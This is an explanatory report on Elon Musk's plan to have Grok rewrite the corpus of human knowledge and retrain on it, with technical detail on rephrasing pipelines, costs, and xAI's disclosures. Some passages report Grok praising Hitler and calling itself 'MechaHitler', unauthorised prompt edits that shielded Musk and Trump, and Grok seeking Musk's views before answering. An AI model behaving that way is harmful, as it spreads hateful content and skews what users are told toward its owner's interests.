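# Musk's plan to retrain Grok on an AI-rewritten corpus of human knowledge

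## What did Musk propose, and why start with the training data?

Grok is a family of large language models, AI systems that learn from enormous amounts of text and produce new text one small piece at a time. Elon Musk's company xAI develops Grok and offers it as a chatbot, in its own app and on Musk's social network X. (SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in early 2026, and the business has been called SpaceXAI since that July.) In June 2025 Musk announced that xAI would use Grok to rewrite the text such models learn from, then retrain Grok on the rewritten version.

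### The posts of June 2025

Musk announced the plan mainly in one short post on X. *Elon Musk says he is using his AI tool Grok* (Ngo, 2025) dates the post to 20 June, while the copy in VOI's *Elon Musk Announces Plans To Use Grok 3.5 To Re-investigate Human Knowledge* is dated 21 June; the date depends on the time zone. xAI would use Grok 3.5, an upcoming model with "advanced reasoning" that Musk thought might deserve the name Grok 4, to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors". It would then retrain Grok on the result.

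Musk gave his reason in one more sentence of the post, which Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* (2025) quotes in full: "Far too much garbage in any foundation model trained on uncorrected data." A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which a company builds its products, and a language model's corpus is all the text the company trains it on. By writing "any", Musk included the models of xAI's competitors as well as Grok.

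Around the same time, Musk asked X users to reply to his post with "divisive facts" for use in training, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge"* reported. By this he meant things that are "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true". The replies included Holocaust denial and other conspiracy theories, according to Axios. Musk did not explain how xAI would separate true submissions from false ones, or whether it would use them in the rewritten corpus or in a later stage of training.

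Musk announced his plan to rewrite the corpus within three days of criticizing one of Grok's answers. A user had asked whether the left or the right had been more politically violent since 2016. The New World's *Grok incurs its owner Musk's ire* quotes Grok's reply that the data suggested right-wing violence had been "more frequent and deadly". Grok gave the January 6 Capitol riot and the 2019 mass shooting in El Paso as examples, and added that bias in the reporting might distort the comparison. According to Gizmodo, Musk called the answer a "major fail" and "objectively false" on 17 June, accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and wrote that he was "working on it". But Grok had cited government sources, including the Department of Homeland Security, as Gold pointed out in CNN's *Elon Musk isn't happy with his AI chatbot*.

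Musk had other grievances of the same kind. Ngo reported that when Catturd, a right-wing podcast account, complained that Grok had turned into "woke fake news", Musk answered "Shame on you, @Grok". Musk also objected that Grok had treated The Atlantic and the BBC as credible news sources, as Harrison Dupré described in *Why Elon Musk Is Furious and Publicly Raging at His Own AI*. These complaints were about politics, a political commentator and the trust that news organisations deserve, rather than simple errors such as a wrong date or sum.

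There was also an older, less political reason to have a model write training text. *Elon Musk says AI has already gobbled up all human-produced data* (Rogelberg, 2025) reported Musk's claim in January 2025 that AI developers had used up human-written text and now relied on synthetic data, meaning text written by models. The same report described synthetic data as prone to hallucination, in which models make up statements and present them as fact. Having a model rewrite the corpus to remove garbage could therefore also add false statements to it.

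### The fuller account of September 2025

Musk gave more detail in September 2025 at the All-In Summit, the All-In podcast's conference, where he described the work as already under way. He said xAI was using "heavy amounts of inference compute", meaning computing power for running a trained model rather than training one. Grok would take a source, such as a Wikipedia page, and work out what was true, partially true, false or missing. It would then write a new version that left out the false statements, fixed the half-truths and supplied any context the original lacked. The method was also meant to cover books, PDFs, websites and "every form of information".

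Musk's mention of half-truths is new. In June he had spoken only of deleting errors and adding missing information. Half-truths are also the hardest part because, unlike a false date, they can be accurate in every word and still mislead through the context they give or leave out. To correct one, Grok would need a standard for what a fair account of the subject contains.

The boldest version of the plan came from an interviewer, who said Musk had already told people that the next training run would not start from the common web and Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages that many developers draw on for training data. According to the interviewer, Musk had also said he expected an "enormous amount of synthetic data". Musk began his answer with "Yeah" and went straight on to the rewriting, without repeating or correcting the point about Common Crawl.

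Two published transcripts, Speak AI's *Elon Musk on DOGE, Optimus, Starlink Smartphones, Evolving with AI* and The Singju Post's *Tesla CEO Elon Musk on All-In Podcast* (2025), agree closely on all of this except who called Wikipedia "so biased". The Singju Post attributes the line to Musk. Speak AI, which labels each voice separately, attributes it to an interviewer. That must be right, because the speaker then urges that a corrected Wikipedia be made public, and the reply is a promise to talk to "the team", which only Musk could have made. An interviewer also came up with the name Grokipedia for the public version, and xAI launched an online encyclopedia under that name the following month.

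In both transcripts, Musk talks about removing falsehoods from the training data. Fortune (2025), reporting on Grokipedia's launch, instead presented the rewriting as something Grok would do in its answers to users.

### How developers make a model like Grok

xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) puts the training corpus for that model, which came out in July 2026, at more than 10 trillion tokens. A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, about three quarters of an English word, so this is more than 7.5 trillion words. Most of the data comes from the public internet, and xAI's own crawler gathered pages from January 2024 to June 2026. The rest includes licensed material, conversations with users, and synthetic data from Grok and other xAI models.

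Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model works through the corpus and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program then computes a penalty, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that does come next in the text. The penalty is about 0.1 if the model gave that token a probability of 90%, and about 4.6 if it gave it 1%. To reduce the penalty, the program adjusts the model's parameters, also known as weights, which are the billions of numbers that determine its output. The American Prospect (2025) puts the number of repetitions at a few trillion and calls this the expensive part. The result is a base model, which can continue any text but does not yet behave like an assistant.

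The penalty in pretraining depends on how well the model predicts the text, and nothing checks whether the text is true. If a page repeats a myth, the model lowers its penalty by predicting the myth, just as it does by predicting a correct statement on another page. This is the technical basis of Musk's complaint about garbage, and it is correct. But not every error in the corpus becomes an error in the model's answers, because the model also learns to distinguish kinds of text, and correct statements of the same fact outnumber many errors.

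Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes three steps after pretraining. The model first goes through a round of "targeted mid-training" to improve particular knowledge and skills. It then learns from example answers in supervised fine-tuning. Finally, in reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and a reward signal from humans or other models strengthens the better ones. SiliconANGLE describes the last two steps in the same order for Grok 4.6, a later model.

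A company can most directly teach a model manners and opinions in post-training, and xAI was already doing so before June 2025. Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on woke*, drawing on internal documents and conversations with seven current and former employees, reported that xAI told the "tutors" who prepare and label its training examples to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". One of their sample questions was whether it is possible to be racist against white people.

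The system prompt comes last and involves no training. It is a set of standing instructions that the company places before each conversation, and a new one can change a chatbot's behaviour quickly, without a full update of the model, as Fortune (2025) explained in an article on Grok's July 2025 instructions. Those instructions told Grok to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), xAI traced what it called Grok's "undesired responses" of 8 July to a handful of sentences in the instructions, including one that described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". In February, an xAI employee had altered the system prompt so that Grok would ignore sources describing Musk or Donald Trump as spreaders of misinformation. According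 to The Decoder, xAI confirmed the change, said that nobody had authorised it and reversed it.

Musk's plan would change the training corpus. If he meant a full retraining, as the interviewer interpreted it, xAI would then have to pretrain a new base model on the new text and repeat post-training. The system prompt could stay the same. "Retrain on that" could also mean something smaller, such as further training an existing model on rewritten pages, and it is unclear from the June post which Musk meant.

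Rumman Chowdhury, the head of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence and a former Twitter employee, told Axios that changing the training data to suit one's goals would be "fairly expensive". Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, told Gold that retraining from scratch would take a great deal of time and money. Gold added that new prompts or adjustments to the existing weights could be faster, since they keep what the model has already learned. But Musk objected to keeping what the model had learned. An instruction to distrust the media can make Grok hedge or change its emphasis, but it can't supply a fact that was never in the corpus or remove errors the model picked up in pretraining. Starting with the training data therefore makes sense if the problem lies there.

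### A more accurate model and a model with a different outlook

Musk's plan promises to make Grok more accurate and to change its outlook. He was still using the language of accuracy in July 2026, when he called Grok 4.5 "maximally truth-seeking" compared with its competitors, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. The complaints that led up to the June post and the request for divisive facts suggest that he also wanted a change of outlook, as does his earlier claim that other AI models suffer from an ideological "mind virus", reported by Kumar (2025) in *'Too much garbage': Elon Musk plans to retrain Grok AI*.

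Musk seems to treat correcting errors and moving Grok to the right as a single aim. If established sources are wrong because they lean left, correcting them will also move the model to the right. That works only if the errors in the corpus mostly lean left, and Musk offered no evidence that they do. A corpus of trillions of words is full of mistakes about chemistry, football results and town populations, and correcting them might not shift Grok's politics.

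The two promises also need different tests. One can measure accuracy by asking the old and new models questions with settled answers and counting the mistakes. Measuring outlook takes something more like an opinion survey, in which many of the questions have no correct answer. In 2025 The New York Times ran a test of this kind, asking Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organisation at the University of Chicago, under the successive system prompts that xAI had used. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes the method. According to figures quoted by FlowingData (2025), by 11 July the answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy, while about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination.

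These shifts came from a change of instructions, without a rewritten corpus. A later Grok that sounds more conservative is therefore poor evidence that xAI has carried out the plan, and no evidence that the model has become more accurate. The fact that a third of the shifts went left also suggests that instructions are a clumsy tool for this purpose, which may be part of the appeal of changing the training data. A source told Gold that Musk's own advisers had warned him Grok "can't just be molded" into his point of view, and that he understood this.

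The two aims cannot always be separated. Divisive facts, as Musk defined them, are true, so adding many of them to the corpus could change a model's emphasis without introducing any false sentences. The answer that started the quarrel was a factual claim about which side had committed more violence, and its truth depends partly on which incidents count as political. Grok's sources supported the claim, but Musk called it objectively false. The claim would appear on thousands of pages in the corpus, and the model rewriting them would have to keep, qualify or remove it each time.

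## How would a model rewrite its own training corpus?

Musk has described only part of the process. Grok would judge a source and rewrite it, and xAI would retrain Grok on the result. On 31 October 2025, a few days after Grokipedia went live, Musk said his team had told Grok to go through the top million Wikipedia articles, meaning it should "research the rest of the internet" and correct them, according to PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation. He was talking about the encyclopedia, but a model rewriting training data would also need to search for evidence.

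In these accounts Musk did not mention removing duplicates, splitting long documents, breaking passages into single claims, checking the rewritten text or mixing it with text Grok had not rewritten. Judging by other developers' published methods, xAI would probably need all of these steps too.

### From source to retrained model

xAI would begin by choosing what to rewrite. Musk wants to cover everything, but much of a web crawl is hardly worth correcting. Su, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Nemotron-CC*, describe how NVIDIA turned Common Crawl into a training dataset. They sorted the pages into five quality levels and had a model reword only the best and the worst, because they lacked the time and computing power for the middle. They also removed near-identical pages and long repeated passages. Two earlier datasets from the same crawl contained around 80% near-duplicates.

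Duplicates do more harm when the rewriter is correcting facts. If forty copies of a page contain the same false sentence and Grok checks each copy separately, it may correct thirty and leave ten unchanged, so the new corpus will contain contradictory statements.

Grok would then need to work on short passages, because models drop content when they reword long ones. *Rephrasing the Web* (Maini, Seto et al., 2024) found that passages of more than 300 tokens often lost information when reworded. But short passages make fact-checking harder, because the sentence that qualifies a claim may be several pages later.

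Grok would list the separate claims in each passage. "The mill opened in 1874 and closed in 1931" contains two, and either could be wrong. Other claims depend on a chain of facts. *CECOR* (2026), which presents a method for correcting factual errors, breaks such claims into reasoning steps and plants errors in individual steps to create training data for a model that corrects them.

Grok would look for evidence on each claim and give one of Musk's four verdicts: true, partly true, false or missing. Grok can't find missing claims by checking a page line by line, because they aren't on it. The plan can make the corpus more accurate only if Grok's verdicts are right more often than the text they overrule.

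Grok could rewrite each passage in full, as Musk's phrase "rewrite the page" suggests, or it could produce only a list of edits. *RePro* (2025) describes an earlier editing system, ProX, in which a large model wrote small editing programs for pieces of text and a model with only 0.3 billion parameters then learned to do the same. Edits take less compute than full rewrites and leave correct sentences unchanged.

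A check on the output has to catch corrections that the evidence does not support, as well as accidental changes to sound sentences. Correction can make a text worse. *FactCorrector* (2026) tests a correction method called CRITIC on long answers. CRITIC raised factual precision, roughly the share of claims that are correct, from 0.78 to 0.90 with Llama 3.3 70B, but lowered it from 0.62 to 0.58 with GPT-OSS-120B.

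Finally, xAI would mix the new text with unrewritten text and train on the mixture. Developers who reword text do this to keep the variety of human writing and to guard against model collapse, the decline that can occur when models train on the output of earlier models. For Musk's plan, mixing would also reintroduce the errors that Grok had removed.

### Rephrasing is already routine

Large parts of this process already run at scale for a more modest purpose, rephrasing, in which a model restates a source in other words and keeps its facts. In a version called WRAP, Maini and colleagues had Mistral-7B, a small open model, reword pages from a cleaned web crawl called C4 in several styles, including a Wikipedia-like style and a question-and-answer format. They trained models of about 1.3 billion parameters on equal parts original and reworded text. The models averaged 49.4% on eight tests of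 general understanding, against 47.4% for a model trained on the original pages alone, and training went about three times as fast.

Maini and colleagues attributed the gain to cleaner text and to styles closer to those of the tests. They said explicitly that rewording cannot give a model new knowledge.

Su and colleagues used the method on a much larger scale. Their dataset holds 6.3 trillion tokens, including 1.9 trillion written by Mistral NeMo, a 12-billion-parameter model. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, about half of them from this dataset, scored 70.3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same number of tokens, scored 65.3.

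Better filtering accounts for part of that lead. In a comparison that isolated the effect of rewording low-quality pages, the average score over ten tests rose from 52.5 to 54.0. The MMLU score fell from 48.2 to 47.1, and Su and colleagues thought such drops might come from misinformation introduced by the rewording. They had not checked the reworded text for accuracy or fidelity to the source.

*Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, added such a check. Moonshot's rewriter worked through long documents piece by piece, keeping the surrounding context in view, and a further step compared the meaning of each rewritten passage with its source. The developers also tested what rewording does for memory, using an early version of the model and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

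| Training text | Correct answers on SimpleQA |
|---|---|
| Original text, repeated 10 times | 23.76% |
| One rewording, repeated 10 times | 27.39% |
| Ten different rewordings, each used once | 28.94% |

A model thus learns a fact better from ten different wordings than from ten repetitions of the same wording. The same presumably holds for false statements, so rewording could reinforce any error the rewriter misses. For the final model, Moonshot reworded each body of text at most twice. *Kimi K2* still lists factual accuracy and hallucination among the open problems in extending the method to more kinds of text.

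By 2026, the amount of synthetic text had reached the size of a whole training corpus. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens that the data company DatologyAI produced for a model trained on 17 trillion tokens in all. About 6.5 trillion of the synthetic tokens came from rephrasing web pages. The size of Musk's plan therefore does not make it far-fetched.

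*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful comparison of rephrasing methods so far. The researchers repeatedly trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model on 21 billion tokens, normally half original and half reworded, changing one ingredient at a time. Training on the unaltered web pages gave an average score of 11.82 across twelve tests, and mixing in Wikipedia-style rewordings raised this to 13.14. But DCLM, a different filtered web dataset, reached 13.77 without any rewording, and only one of eight older rewording prompts clearly beat it. Turning pages into tutorials, lists of questions, tables or maths problems worked better, scoring between 14.30 and 15.31.

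Original text was still necessary. With the tutorial format, a model trained only on reworded pages scored 12.32, while one trained on a mixture of reworded and original pages scored 14.30. Results were best when reworded pages made up 60% to 80% of the mixture.

The size of the rewriting model hardly mattered above about a billion parameters, and neither did how reliably it completed the task. When asked for maths problems with solutions, the small model SmolLM2 gave a complete solution in only 68% of a sample of its outputs, while Qwen 3 always did. Models trained on SmolLM2's text still did better on tests, which Niklaus and colleagues attribute to the text's greater variety. These results suggest that useful training text can be produced cheaply, but higher scores on tests like these wouldn't show that a rewritten corpus contains fewer errors.

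### Keeping facts and changing them

All of these methods treat the source as the authority, so any change to its claims is a defect. Musk wants factual rewriting, in which the model changes some of the claims on purpose.

Maini and colleagues could use a small model because rephrasing a page required no knowledge of its subject. Correcting a page's facts requires knowing, or finding out, what its author got wrong. Moonshot's method of comparing the rewrite with its source would also be the wrong check, since a successful correction makes the two texts agree less. xAI would have to check new claims against the evidence and unchanged claims against the source.

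An invented paragraph makes the contrast concrete:

> The Halvern cotton mill opened in 1874 and soon employed a third of the town. It closed in 1931 because the union's wage demands had made its cloth too expensive.

Suppose that the company register gives the opening year as 1847. Historians disagree about whether wages or a collapse in export orders closed the mill. The paragraph also leaves out a fire that destroyed half the looms in 1929. A good rephrasing keeps all three faults:

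> Halvern's cotton mill opened in 1874 and soon employed one in three townspeople. The union's wage demands made its cloth too expensive, and the mill shut in 1931.

A factual rewriting might read:

> The Halvern cotton mill opened in 1847 and soon employed a third of the town. A fire destroyed half its looms in 1929, and it closed in 1931. Historians disagree about whether high wages or a collapse in export orders was the main cause.

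The date is the easy part to correct, because one document is enough to establish it. But if the mill employed a third of the town by 1880, "soon" was fair with an opening year of 1874 and is misleading with the corrected year, 1847. The rewriter would have to notice that "soon" depended on the date.

No document settles why the mill closed. Grok could report the disagreement, as here, keep the sentence about the union, or delete it, and each choice could count as removing a half-truth. The fire happened and is relevant, but the paragraph omits many other facts about the mill, and mentioning the fire just before the closure suggests that it was a cause. So the rewriter has to judge what to stress even when every sentence it adds is accurate.

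Models also change facts when nobody wants them to. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Signal Live?*, reworded French medical web pages for Doctolib, a health technology company, and told the model not to invent any medical facts, values or entities. An audit of 501 pairs of source and reworded text still flagged invented facts in 9.0%, a changed clinical relation in 3.6% and an altered negation in 1.6%. Overall, 10.4% had at least one of these faults. If that rate held for all 13.6 million reworded documents, about 1.4 million would be affected. Such errors are harder to spot when the model is allowed to correct claims, because an invented fact and a proper correction both differ from the source.

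Some developers accept this risk openly. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a November report on a group of open-source models, describes an approach to training data that prioritizes diversity, grounds the text in real sources and skips verification in many of its processes. This is reasonable when the aim is a capable model and a moderate number of errors does little harm, but it would defeat the purpose of a corpus promoted as free of errors.

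One finding in the older work seems to support Musk. Maini and colleagues tested their models on TruthfulQA, which measures whether models repeat popular misconceptions. A model trained only on reworded text scored 44.0%, compared with 34.1% for one trained on original pages. They suggested that the rewording model had corrected misconceptions. When they mixed the original pages back in, the score fell to 40.6%, which would fit with the old errors returning.

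But most of the gain probably came from practice with the question format. In a smaller comparison from the same paper, a model trained on text reworded as questions and answers scored 43.0% on the same test, while one trained on text reworded in the style of Wikipedia scored 36.3%. If the rewording model had been correcting errors, both styles should have benefited.

The published work closest to Musk's plan comes from Meta. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) used a finished model to guide the pretraining of a new one. They cut documents into pieces of 128 tokens. The new model read the text so far and wrote several continuations, and a stronger model scored them. Training then made the better continuations more likely. In the safety experiments, the researchers also trained a rewriter that replaced unsafe continuations with safe ones and copied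 the rest unchanged.

The experiments on factual accuracy used no rewriter. The judge compared each continuation with the human text, which it was instructed to treat as accurate, and gave 1 for no hallucination, 0.5 for a possible one and 0 for a definite one. This training raised a pretrained 1.4-billion-parameter model's score on a set of factuality tests from 42.3 to 57.6, while ordinary further training raised it only to 44.0. GPT-OSS-120B was the judge both in training and in several of the tests, which may have inflated the scores, but scores also rose on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, which need no judge.

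Tan and colleagues show that a strong model can make a new model more factual during pretraining. They used human-written text as the standard for the new model, whereas Musk wants to correct human-written text, so their result is not evidence that his version would work.

### What the rewriting would cost

A rule of thumb gives the order of magnitude of the computation required. It uses the number of active parameters, *N*, which are those a model uses for each token. (Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion per token.) Processing a token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, or 2*N* operations. Training also requires calculating how each parameter should change, which takes about 4*N* more operations, for a total of about 6*N* per token.

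Now let *D* be the number of tokens in the corpus and *k* the number of tokens that the rewriter has to process for each source token. If the rewriter and the new model are the same size, then:

- rewriting takes 2*N* × *kD* operations
- one training pass takes 6*N* × *D* operations
- rewriting therefore costs *k*/3 times as much as the training pass

This illustration assumes 100 billion active parameters, 15 trillion source tokens and a *k* of 5, which might consist of one token read from the source, two of evidence, one of reasoning and one of rewritten text. These figures do not come from xAI. Under these assumptions, rewriting takes 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations and training takes 9 × 10²⁴, so the two together require about 2.7 times as many operations as training alone.

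The compute needed for rewriting depends heavily on *k*. If Grok searched widely and reasoned at length about every claim, *k* could reach 30, and rewriting would take ten times as much compute as training. If xAI rewrote only a tenth of the corpus, such as the encyclopedic pages and textbooks, at a *k* of 5, rewriting would take a sixth as much compute as training.

Ordinary rephrasing takes far less compute because a very small model can do it. A one-billion-parameter model that reads and writes each token once would need less than 1% of the operations that the training pass does. Musk can't count on that saving, because his rewrite requires the best judgement available.

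Counting operations also underestimates the chip time needed for rewriting, because a model writes its output one token after another, which uses the chips less efficiently than training does. By the rule of thumb, Maini and colleagues' rewording of 85 billion tokens with a 7-billion-parameter model should have taken about as much chip time as training their 1.3-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens. They report about 25,000 GPU-hours for the rewording (a GPU is the kind of chip that does this work) and about 6,000 for the training, although the training speed they give implies nearly 11,000. The rewording therefore took two to four times as much chip time as the rule predicts.

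Speeds measured in 2026 support a similar conclusion. Niklaus and colleagues used SmolLM2 to produce FinePhrase, a dataset of 486 billion reworded tokens, in about 14,700 GPU-hours, or 33 million tokens per GPU-hour. An earlier project that used a 70-billion-parameter model produced about 1.1 million tokens per GPU-hour. At that slower speed, rewriting 15 trillion tokens would take nearly 14 million GPU-hours, or about eight weeks on 10,000 chips, not counting any search for evidence.

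xAI would not have to pay this for every model. Maini and colleagues point out that a developer can train many models on the same reworded text, and that the work can run on whatever chips happen to be idle. But Musk's plan has Grok judging the facts, and if each better Grok is to correct the mistakes of the last one, xAI will have to pay for the rewriting again.

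## Has Grok been retrained on a rewritten corpus?

Nobody outside Grok's developer can say for certain. The company described Grok's training in the model cards for Grok 4, 4.1, 4.20, 4.5 and 4.6 and in two summaries published under EU law. None of them mentions using a model to correct or rewrite the training sources. But most are general enough to fit a rewritten corpus, so the omission is weak evidence either way.

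Grok 4 is unlikely to have been trained on a rewritten corpus. Musk seems to have meant it to do the rewriting, and it came out on 9 July 2025, less than three weeks after his post. The rewritten corpus would have gone into a later model.

### What the company disclosed about each model

A model card is a document in which a developer describes a model's training and test results. xAI released Grok 4 without one, as Nolan reported in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (2025). Another article from that time, *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, lists the training datasets among the things xAI had not disclosed. A card followed in August. Since then the company and Musk have disclosed the following:

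| Model | Release | Disclosed training data |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Public internet data, third-party data, data from users or contractors, internally generated data |
| Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | A "general purpose data corpus" |
| Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | The same four kinds as Grok 4 |
| Grok 4.20 | February 2026 | Public, third-party and internally generated data |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | The same four kinds as Grok 4, plus coding data from Cursor |
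| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | Grok 4.5's data, plus model-written technical text, engineering texts and more Cursor data |
| Grok 4.7 | September 2026 | Cursor data |
| Grok 4.8 | In beta testing, December 2026 | Revised fine-tuning examples |
| Grok 5 | Not released | SpaceX engineering data planned |

"Internally generated data" could mean anything from sample conversations to a rewritten encyclopedia. The phrase was already in the list of training data in xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), so its presence in later cards doesn't show that the plan went ahead. The *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) repeats the list almost word for word. xAI shortened the list for Grok 4.20, and the *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) is even vaguer. The only processing steps xAI named for Grok 4 and 4.1 were de-duplication and classification, which remove or sort texts without changing their content.

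Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) grades AI developers on how much they disclose. Its December 2025 *xAI Transparency Report* gave xAI 0 on all 20 questions about data. One question covers every processing method that substantively changes the content of the data, so a developer would report factual rewriting there. CRFM's verdict of "no information provided" on data sources seems a little harsh, since the Grok 4 card names some broad kinds of sources, but the card doesn't answer the question about processing methods.

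The EU summaries are more detailed. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish them, as Maynard explains in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*. On the official form, developers list the models that produced synthetic data, but they don't have to say whether those models worked from existing texts. In the 12 August 2026 version of its summary, xAI (by then renamed SpaceXAI) named Grok 4.3 as one of those models. It said other models added data in domains, languages, tasks and formats where specialized material was scarce, and wrote examples for purposes such as reasoning, coding and safety. This overlaps with Musk's aim of adding missing information, but the company did not list correcting errors as a purpose.

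A full retraining needs a new base model, and Grok 4.5 has one. Musk said it was built on V9, a base model with 1.5 trillion parameters, about three times as many as the model then running Grok on X, according to IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026). V9 finished training around May 2026, which would have left almost a year for rewriting. Data from Cursor, an AI coding tool that SpaceX bought in 2026, was added later, in what Musk called supplemental training, so it is not evidence of what corpus the company used to pretrain V9.

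Grok 4.5 may also have learned by accident from some rewritten text in Grokipedia, which went online in October 2025. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) gives January 2026 as the cutoff for pretraining data, so the company's crawler could have collected Grokipedia's pages along with the rest of the web, unless someone filtered them out. If it did, they would make up only a small part of the corpus.

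Grok 4.6 can't be a full retraining, because SpaceXAI built it from a saved copy of Grok 4.5. But it is the clearest documented case of Grok being trained on its own output. According to SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), versions of Grok 4.5 worked through tasks in science, software engineering and office work, other models screened out faulty attempts, and SpaceXAI used the rest for supervised fine-tuning. A longer round of supplemental training used model-written text chosen for reasoning and advanced technical concepts. This is ordinary synthetic data, meant to teach skills.

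The other data sources Musk and the company discussed in 2026 were private and mostly technical. *马斯克：SpaceX的工程数据将被用于训练Grok大模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Musk announced in July that SpaceX's engineering data, except for material under US arms export controls, would go into supplemental training for a model of about 2 trillion parameters. In August he told SpaceX employees to think of themselves as Grok's "parents" (Hong, 2026, *‘It will inherit your thoughts’*). In September, Bloomberg reported that SpaceX had informally discussed buying customer and operational records from failed or struggling startups. *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the talks might not lead to a deal.

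Such records would give Grok text that its competitors don't have, whereas Musk originally complained about text available to every developer. The company could pursue both aims at once, but its public statements in 2026 were mainly about coding and engineering.

Grok 4.8 had finished pretraining by 10 November 2026 and entered reinforcement learning, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026). Musk blamed part of the model's delay on a "rewrite" of software, in which engineers had replaced the existing training and inference programs with new ones in C and C++. The team also revised the examples for supervised fine-tuning, which could change Grok's opinions without any change to the pretraining corpus.

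Grok 5 was still unreleased on 7 December 2026, though Musk had planned it for the first quarter of the year. *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), an overview by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, describes his plans for it. In April, Musk said the company was training models with 6 trillion and 10 trillion parameters, without saying which would become Grok 5. In August he said that all the data SpaceX had produced in 25 years would go into it. On 10 November he guessed that Grok 5 would overtake Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, perhaps in another two or three months. In September he had suggested that it might surpass every existing model, according to IT之家's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026). Neither article mentions a rewritten corpus, though a new flagship would be a natural place to use one.

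### How xAI changed Grok's outlook in 2025

Most of the changes in Grok that outsiders can trace came from its system prompt. In February 2025, an edit to the prompt shielded Musk and Trump. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, which xAI blamed on another unauthorised change to the prompt. xAI also added "truth-seeking and neutrality" to the core beliefs set out for Grok that month.

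In early July, xAI told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. On 8 July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler in posts on X, called itself "MechaHitler" and attacked people with Jewish surnames. xAI removed the instruction. The New York Times reported that xAI told Grok on 11 July to be more independent and not to "blindly trust" secondary sources such as the mainstream media, and that it restored the earlier instruction on 15 July.

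xAI attributed the incident to a handful of sentences in Grok's instructions and an update to code that ran before the model. The update was live for 16 hours and made Grok prone to echo users' posts, including extremist ones. xAI said the fault was independent of the underlying language model. The update explains the timing of Grok's extremist posts, which began after it went live and stopped once xAI reversed it, but doesn't fully explain their content. An instruction to be unafraid of giving offence contains no praise of Hitler, so Grok must have got that from the posts it was answering, its training data or both.

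Musk put more of the blame on the training data. Later in July he wrote on X that he had spent hours trying to fix Grok's politics through the system prompt, but that too much garbage was coming from the base model. He said later models would do better because xAI was being more selective about their training data. Selecting data means leaving out bad pages rather than correcting them, so the filtering described in the model cards fits this remark better than it fits the June plan. xAI may have both filtered and rewritten the data, or may have found that filtering was enough.

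Musk's views can also reach users without Grok being trained on them. Within a week of Grok 4's release, users noticed that it sometimes searched X for Musk's opinion before answering questions on controversial topics such as the Middle East conflict. xAI explained that the model had reasoned that, as an AI, it had no opinion of its own, and so had looked for what Musk or the company thought. The behavior required only a search tool and information about who owned the model. xAI then added an instruction that answers must come from Grok's "independent analysis".

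### What tests of Grok's politics can show

The New York Times surveyed Grok's answers in 2025 and tied shifts in them to particular versions of the system prompt. In the figures quoted by FlowingData, the answers moved right more often than left. The newspaper also asked Grok whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Before the July changes, Grok answered that it could not say without more data, and afterwards it answered that the left had been.

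The earlier answer differs from the June answer that angered Musk, in which Grok pointed to the right. Grok's answer to one question can therefore vary with the setting, so a single striking reply is poor evidence of a lasting change. The July answer also combines two changes, since Grok was willing to give a verdict and also chose a side. A prompt that discourages hedging can move a model's score on a political survey because the model stops declining to answer.

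The same problem affects comparisons between chatbots. In one example reported by Fox News, Grok answered yes to a question, ChatGPT answered no, and Gemini and Claude answered that the situation was too nuanced for either. One question can't establish whether a model is truth-seeking or where it belongs on a political scale, though a Grok supporter cited the answers as proof of Grok's truth-seeking.

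xAI has also run its own tests. For the Grok 4 card, xAI measured what it called soft bias, meaning that a model frames its factual answers more favourably to one side. Testers asked each question in both directions, for example whether conservatives are more violent than liberals and whether liberals are more violent than conservatives. A second model then compared the two answers and scored the pair 0 for no bias, 0.5 for some bias or 1 for significant bias.

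Grok 4 averaged 0.36, so between 36% of the pairs (if every biased pair had significant bias) and 72% (if every biased pair had only some bias) were biased. xAI reported that adding instructions to the system prompt had sharply reduced political bias, but gave no score for Grok 4 without those instructions.

The model cards for Grok 4.1 and 4.20 contain no political-bias result. In July 2026, SpaceXAI reported an "epistemic bias" rate of 20.4% for Grok 4.5, again measured using opposing framings of the same question. The table of contents of the Grok 4.6 card lists no such test.

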